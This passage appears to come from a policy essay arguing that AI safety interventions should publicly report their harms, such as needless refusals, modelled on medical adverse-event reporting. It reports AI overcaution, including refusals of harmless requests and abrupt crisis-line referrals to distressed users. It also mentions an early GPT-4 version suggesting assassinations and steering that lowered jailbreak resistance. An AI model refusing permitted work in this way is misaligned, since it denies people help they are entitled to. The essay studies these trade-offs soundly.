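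Such a system could hold a public table of harms, with one extra field to mark two entries as "before" and "after" the same intervention. However, software can collect only published results, so the table would have gaps where nobody ran a test.

### Getting researchers to comply

Medicine has tried several means of enforcement, and the voluntary ones did worst. Junqueira and colleagues found that half the items in the 2004 harms checklist never got above 50% compliance. Promises to share data have done no better. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had offered to share data on request. In 1,669 cases (93%), they did not share it. An alignment paper should therefore get little credit for saying that its omitted results are "available on request".

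STREAM is also voluntary. Reed and colleagues used it to grade three reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which they chose for their unusual detail. They found seven criteria that no report met, including stating what would falsify the conclusions. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the grades show what developers omit without a checklist, but not how well a checklist works.

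Making a checklist a condition of publication seems to help. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. The conference introduced a checklist in 2019, and the share rose above 75%, even though sharing code remained optional. There was no comparison group, and sharing may have been becoming more common anyway. Authors could also resist a question about harms more than one about code, because sharing code makes a paper look better, while reporting a harm may make it look worse.

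NeurIPS's *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) tell reviewers that answering "no" is typically not grounds for rejection and that authors should be rewarded for being open about limitations. This makes it safe to be honest, but a team could also publish without testing harmless prompts, as long as it admitted this. For papers on alignment interventions, a conference could require authors to test for harms without penalizing them for finding any.

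Journals that want to be stricter can follow the Transparency and Openness Promotion standards, which have three levels. At the first, authors state whether their materials are available; at the second, they deposit them in a public archive; and at the third, the journal reruns the analysis. Rerunning analyses is slow; two editors of a special issue on predicting children's lives spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven. A conference with thousands of papers could reasonably require authors to deposit all their test answers, and then check only a random sample itself.

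Language models might do some of the checking. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) concluded that they were not reliable enough to do it alone. Newer models may well be reliable enough, and a table with fixed rows is easier to check than several pages of prose.

Fixed rows are also the main advantage of a public results table. In the recent knee trials that Camasso and colleagues studied, researchers nearly always reported the number of deaths in the registry, which has a box for it, but usually left it out of the article. Registry reporting was also backed by law, so the difference can't be due to the box alone.

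A law can bind companies that never submit papers to a conference. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that five large developers published and updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, which suggests that legal deadlines prompt companies to produce documents. But the institute judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. A law's wording matters as much as its force. For decades, American drug companies had to send harm data to the regulator but not to doctors. Today's legal duties for AI mostly concern dangerous models, not harmful safeguards.

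On this evidence, the best choice is a short public table that authors must fill in before publishing, with a law to cover developers who would otherwise leave it blank. A voluntary checklist is still worth trying first, to learn which of the nine items people misunderstand before making them compulsory.

### Checks after release, and the cost

A developer can change a system prompt or filter at any time, and the figures in the system card then describe an earlier version of the product. Developers therefore need to repeat the harm tests after such changes. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template safety framework with a section on monitoring after release, which could include these repeat tests.

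The developer could send the same 3,000 harmless prompts through the product as customers receive it and publish the number refused, both monthly and after every change to the model or its safeguards. It would have to keep the prompts private and occasionally replace some of them, running the old and new sets side by side once each time to keep the figures comparable. Twelve tests a year will sometimes give a false alarm, so the first bad month is a reason to retest with new prompts.

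Asking the questions is cheap. Testing 3,000 prompts on two versions produces 6,000 answers. At 500 tokens per answer and $25 per million tokens, they cost $75, and an AI judge might double that. A person who spends 30 seconds on each answer can check 240 of the judge's decisions in two hours. A steering curve with five strengths needs 15,000 answers and no extra training.

The expensive parts are people and training runs. Chemists and nurses have to write realistic prompts, and fluent speakers have to check them in each language. Three seeds, each with a control run on neutral data, mean six training runs instead of one. A university group with a small model can usually afford that, but the developer of a very large model probably wouldn't run all of its post-training six times. It could repeat only the last stage, or use a smaller model, and report which it did.

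McCaslin and colleagues tried to keep STREAM from demanding much more effort than a rigorous evaluation already takes, and found that a few sentences were enough for many of its criteria. A few sentences are also enough to report harms a team has already measured, but testing for new ones takes extra effort. A small paper could reasonably use just one set of matched harmless prompts, one ability test and an evening spent reading 200 answers. A team that can't manage even this can still write that it did not look for harms.

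## Does the comparison with medicine hold, and could equal reporting backfire?

In *Medical Nemesis* (1976), the social critic Ivan Illich described three kinds of iatrogenesis, or harm caused by treatment. Treatments can make patients ill, medical institutions can leave people less able to look after themselves, and people throughout a culture can lose their ways of living with pain. Fukui applied all three to alignment in two preprints from March 2026. In *Iatrogenic Safety*, Wedd added a fourth kind, in which evaluation tools can't detect the failures they are supposed to rule out. Wedd wants developers to treat safety measures as pharmacologists treat drugs, with a known mechanism, documented contraindications and a measured therapeutic window (the range of doses that work without doing serious damage).

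Other writers borrow medicine's procedures without claiming to have found an illness. Participants at a workshop described in *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) wanted hospital AI to be tested in phases and then monitored after release, as drugs are. *Beyond Training* (2026) proposes drug-safety databases as a model for monitoring AI, partly because they are designed for cases where most adverse events are minor and a few are severe and urgent.

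The evidence for iatrogenesis in AI is thin. Fukui's main preprint has a single author. Its abstract describes all four studies as preregistered, but the text lists registrations only for the last three, and the Japanese reversal comes from the first. In the fourth study, Fukui checked whether the instruction to protect others increased the simulated people's use of protective language by more than 20%, as intended. It did in pilot runs but not in any of the four main combinations of model and language, and GPT-4o-mini used 26% less protective language in Japanese. Fukui reports this openly and can't rule out that the instruction had no effect on the two models in those combinations. The check succeeded with Llama, the model that showed the reversal.

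The second preprint argues that harm is built into alignment rather than a side effect of it. It is based on 262 simulations across 42 combinations of conditions, or about six each. Fukui names three results that would have refuted the underlying theory. One is finding no relationship between the "dissociation" index and the complexity of the constraints. But that index rises even when an instruction works perfectly, so the theory was unlikely to fail this test.

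Wedd's work doesn't provide much independent support for the comparison with medicine. Failure-First's *The iatrogenesis of AI safety*, the report behind Wedd's framework, cites Fukui as its outside validation and labels its section on therapeutic doses speculative. Wedd also lists "safety training that reverses its intended effect" in languages other than English. If this refers to Fukui's result, Wedd overstates it, because Fukui changed only the models' instructions, not their training. The controlled experiments on over-refusal and lost reasoning are a much better reason to borrow from medicine.

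### How models differ from patients

If a patient takes a pill and faints, nobody can find out whether that patient would have fainted without it. With a model, researchers can send the same prompt to versions with and without an intervention, ten times each, and compare the answers. They can also vary the intervention's strength. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, lists changing the strength of safeguards among the ways to make an evaluation rigorous.

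This makes it easier to establish what caused an answer, but not what happened to the person who received it. Someone who is refused information about a drug dose might find it in a leaflet a minute later, or might guess the dose. A refusal count is a surrogate for the harm from refusals, as extra heartbeats were for deaths.

Outsiders often can't compare a model with its untreated version, because they don't have access to that version. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives an example of why developers withhold it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 first to be helpful and only then to be harmless. A tester who posed as an anti-AI radical while using the earlier version reported that it suggested assassinating named leaders in the field. In other cases no untreated version exists, because the developer trained the model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time.

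Access may improve in Europe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign the EU code must give independent evaluators adequate access, which can include the model versions with the fewest safety measures. A company is exempt if its model is already proven comparably safe or if it can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The access is meant for assessing systemic risk, so evaluators don't have to use it to count needless refusals.

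Drugs also stay the same for longer than AI models. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule it did a century ago, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. A study with CAST's ten months of follow-up would have outlasted all three. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a significant change to an approved drug's formulation triggers a new review, and suggests that major modifications to AI models could do the same if models needed regulatory approval. Reviewing every new version would be impractical if each review took as long as a drug trial, but a team can run a few thousand prompts in a day.

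The last difference is that a patient in a trial signs a consent form and may benefit from the same drug that causes the harm. When refusal training denies a toxicologist an answer, the person who benefits is a stranger who avoids being poisoned, and neither of them consented. Ioannidis and colleagues point out that even minor harms may matter when healthy people take a treatment, because people at low risk have little to gain. Most chatbot users are in a similar position, since they were never going to build a weapon.

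Some of the people affected are vulnerable. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users in distress whose conversations end abruptly in a scripted referral to a crisis line. Some felt rejected, and one account describes having to "fight with AI to get empathy". The paper calls this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Accounts like these show that the harm occurs, but not how often it occurs or how many people the referrals help.

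### A benefit that tests can't show

The strongest argument against equal reporting is that harms can be much easier to measure than benefits. Researchers can quickly count the homework questions a biology filter refuses, but the filter's benefit may be preventing a single epidemic, which no test can show. A developer who sees precise harms beside an almost empty benefits column might remove a filter worth keeping.

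Rare benefits are also hard to measure in drug trials, but less so than in AI alignment. If a drug prevents one death per thousand patients, researchers can enrol more patients until they can detect the difference. They can't do the same for an alignment intervention meant to prevent a civilisation-wide catastrophe, because there is only one civilisation to observe.

However, a benefit that is hard to measure may also be smaller than its supporters think. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child-safety experts object to evaluations that count every refusal as a success, because a refusal may not help a young person in trouble. They often preferred a chatbot that asked for more context. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues, citing an earlier result involving account deletion, that a safety intervention can leave a model less safe than it was before. A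 plausible mechanism does not guarantee a benefit, as encainide and flecainide showed in medicine.

A worked case helps to separate reporting a harm from deciding how much it matters. Suppose a filter refuses 100,000 harmless requests a month, and each refusal costs the user 50 cents' worth of time. That is $50,000 a month. If the filter is there to prevent an event that would do $1 billion of damage, it pays for itself once it lowers the monthly chance of that event by

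$50,000 / $1,000,000,000 = 1 in 20,000.

Nobody could confirm such a small reduction by waiting to see whether events occur. A filter that just broke even would prevent one event every 20,000 months, or roughly 1,700 years. After two years without an event, the monthly chance could still be as high as about 12% by the rule of three, which is more than 2,000 times the reduction the filter would provide.

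The only figure here that comes from counting is the 100,000 refusals. The others are judgements, and changing them changes the answer:

| Harmless requests refused per month | Cost of each | Damage from the event | Reduction in monthly chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.50 | $1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100,000 | $5 | $1 billion | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 million | $0.50 | $1 billion | 1 in 200 |
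| 100,000 | $0.50 | $100 billion | 1 in 2 million |

Researchers can report how many requests the filter refuses without settling the other questions. A reader who believes the filter lowers the monthly chance by 1 in 1,000 should want to keep it even if it refuses a million harmless requests. Hiding the count wouldn't make anyone's estimate of that chance more accurate.

The calculation leaves out a good deal:

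- *The starting risk.* If the monthly chance of the event is only 1 in 100,000, even a perfect filter can't lower it by 1 in 20,000.
- *Rare but serious refusals.* If one refusal in the 100,000 delays medical treatment and does $200,000 of damage, the monthly cost rises to $250,000 and the filter has to lower the chance by 1 in 4,000.
- *Attackers who go elsewhere.* Someone who gets the same help from another company's model is no less dangerous.
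- *Blocked defenders.* The filter may turn away a vaccine researcher whose work would have made the event less likely.
- *False security.* Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work can make people think a system's risks are low, so that they skip other precautions. It can also make a system just safe enough for its developer to want to release it, but not safe enough for the release to benefit society.
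- *Fairness.* Biologists may bear most of the cost, and an average of 50 cents conceals that.

It also leaves out the alternatives. Suppose a narrower filter refuses only 20,000 harmless requests, at a cost of $10,000, and lowers the chance by 1 in 21,000 instead of 1 in 20,000. The wider filter costs $40,000 more and lowers the chance by a further 1 in 420,000, which is worth about $2,400. The wider filter breaks even, but the narrower one is clearly better. A developer who hadn't counted the refusals from both couldn't know that. This is probably the best answer to the objection, because developers often choose between two safeguards rather than between a safeguard and nothing.

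The objection still has some force. Readers may well give more weight to a number than to a sentence about a danger, and customers already press developers to refuse less. A report should therefore describe the unmeasured benefit next to the harms, say that it is unmeasured, and include any partial evidence, such as the share of test attacks that the filter stopped. Ioannidis and colleagues prefer the phrase "balance of benefits and harms" to "risk–benefit ratio" because benefits and harms are often too different in kind to divide one by the other. The same is true here, so the dollar figures are useful for testing a judgement but shouldn't go in the results table.

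### Ammunition, misuse and cost

People who oppose safety work will quote reports of its harms. If refusals of harmless prompts rise from 2% to 3%, somebody will write that safety training increases refusals by 50%. But if the report gives both rates, a journalist can correct the misleading impression in one sentence. Without a report, people would argue from anecdotes, such as the refusal to kill a Python process, and nobody could tell how common such refusals are.

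Supporters of safety work already publish harsher criticism than a table of refusals. The forum post *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* gives only about a 60% chance that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far, and its author holds even that view loosely. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, then explains why it would be wrong to stop their research. Wedd says that safety training does protect against known kinds of attack. Opponents can leave out these defences of safety work when they quote, but they could quote any honest report selectively.

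Misuse is a more specific worry, and it depends on the harm. An attacker learns little from a count of needless refusals, because it shows where a model is too strict. But if a steering method weakens a model's resistance to jailbreaks, a full account of that harm would include jailbreaks that work. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some findings only with groups that are working to reduce risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. A team could report that resistance fell from 55% to 30%, as it did in one steered Llama model, and send the prompts to an institute. Users need the percentages, but not the prompts, to decide whether to use the method.

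Small groups can't afford to test for every harm, so a rule requiring them to could push a university team out of safety research. The rule can avoid this by letting the team report that it didn't test for a harm, as long as the team doesn't then claim there was none.

Funders could pay for some of the missing tests. Guest and colleagues argue that governments and foundations should concentrate on work that companies have little reason to do, because companies already want their models to be useful. By the same reasoning, public money should go to testing for harms that customers rarely notice, such as less varied answers or needless refusals in languages with few paying users, while companies can pay for ordinary over-refusal tests themselves.

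### Does naming a harm make people report it?

Reporting harms can backfire, at least in medicine, where a warning in a consent form may lead more patients to report a symptom. It's unclear whether the rate with or without the warning is more accurate, because patients who weren't warned may not have mentioned real symptoms. Ioannidis and colleagues recommend reporting expected and unexpected events separately, so that readers can allow for the warning's effect.

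Complaints about AI can be influenced in the same way. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 5,000 requests a day and 1% of the affected users complain. After the developer publishes the figure, users learn that the filter makes mistakes, and 3% complain. Complaints rise from 50 a day to 150 although the filter hasn't changed. Vague impressions, such as the feeling that a model has become less intelligent, are probably even easier to suggest.

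A fixed set of test prompts avoids most of this, since publishing a refusal rate doesn't change how the same model answers the same questions. The people who grade the answers could still be influenced, unless they work blind. Unlike a patient who worries about nausea and then feels sick, a user can't cause a refusal by expecting one. Some users could avoid the harm once they knew about it. For example, a lawyer who learns that mentioning their profession leads to more refusals can stop mentioning it.

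### What disclosure does to trust

Participants in the healthcare workshop thought that confidence grows when people document and correct mistakes openly. This is an opinion that people at a workshop on trustworthy AI were likely to share, and *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* doesn't measure anyone's trust.

Actual cases are harder to interpret. Anthropic presumably lost some trust in the short run over Fable 5's hidden safeguard, but people objected to its being hidden from users, not to the system card that revealed it. Anthropic had to apologise for something it had disclosed itself, whereas the maker of paroxetine was sued for fraud after Study 329 over what it had allegedly concealed.

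Two cases aren't enough to settle the matter, particularly when one involves a chatbot and the other suicidal teenagers. A developer could test the question by randomly assigning new users to see a table of both benefits and harms or a table of benefits alone. A few months later, after some users have had a harmless question refused, it should ask them all how much they trust the model.
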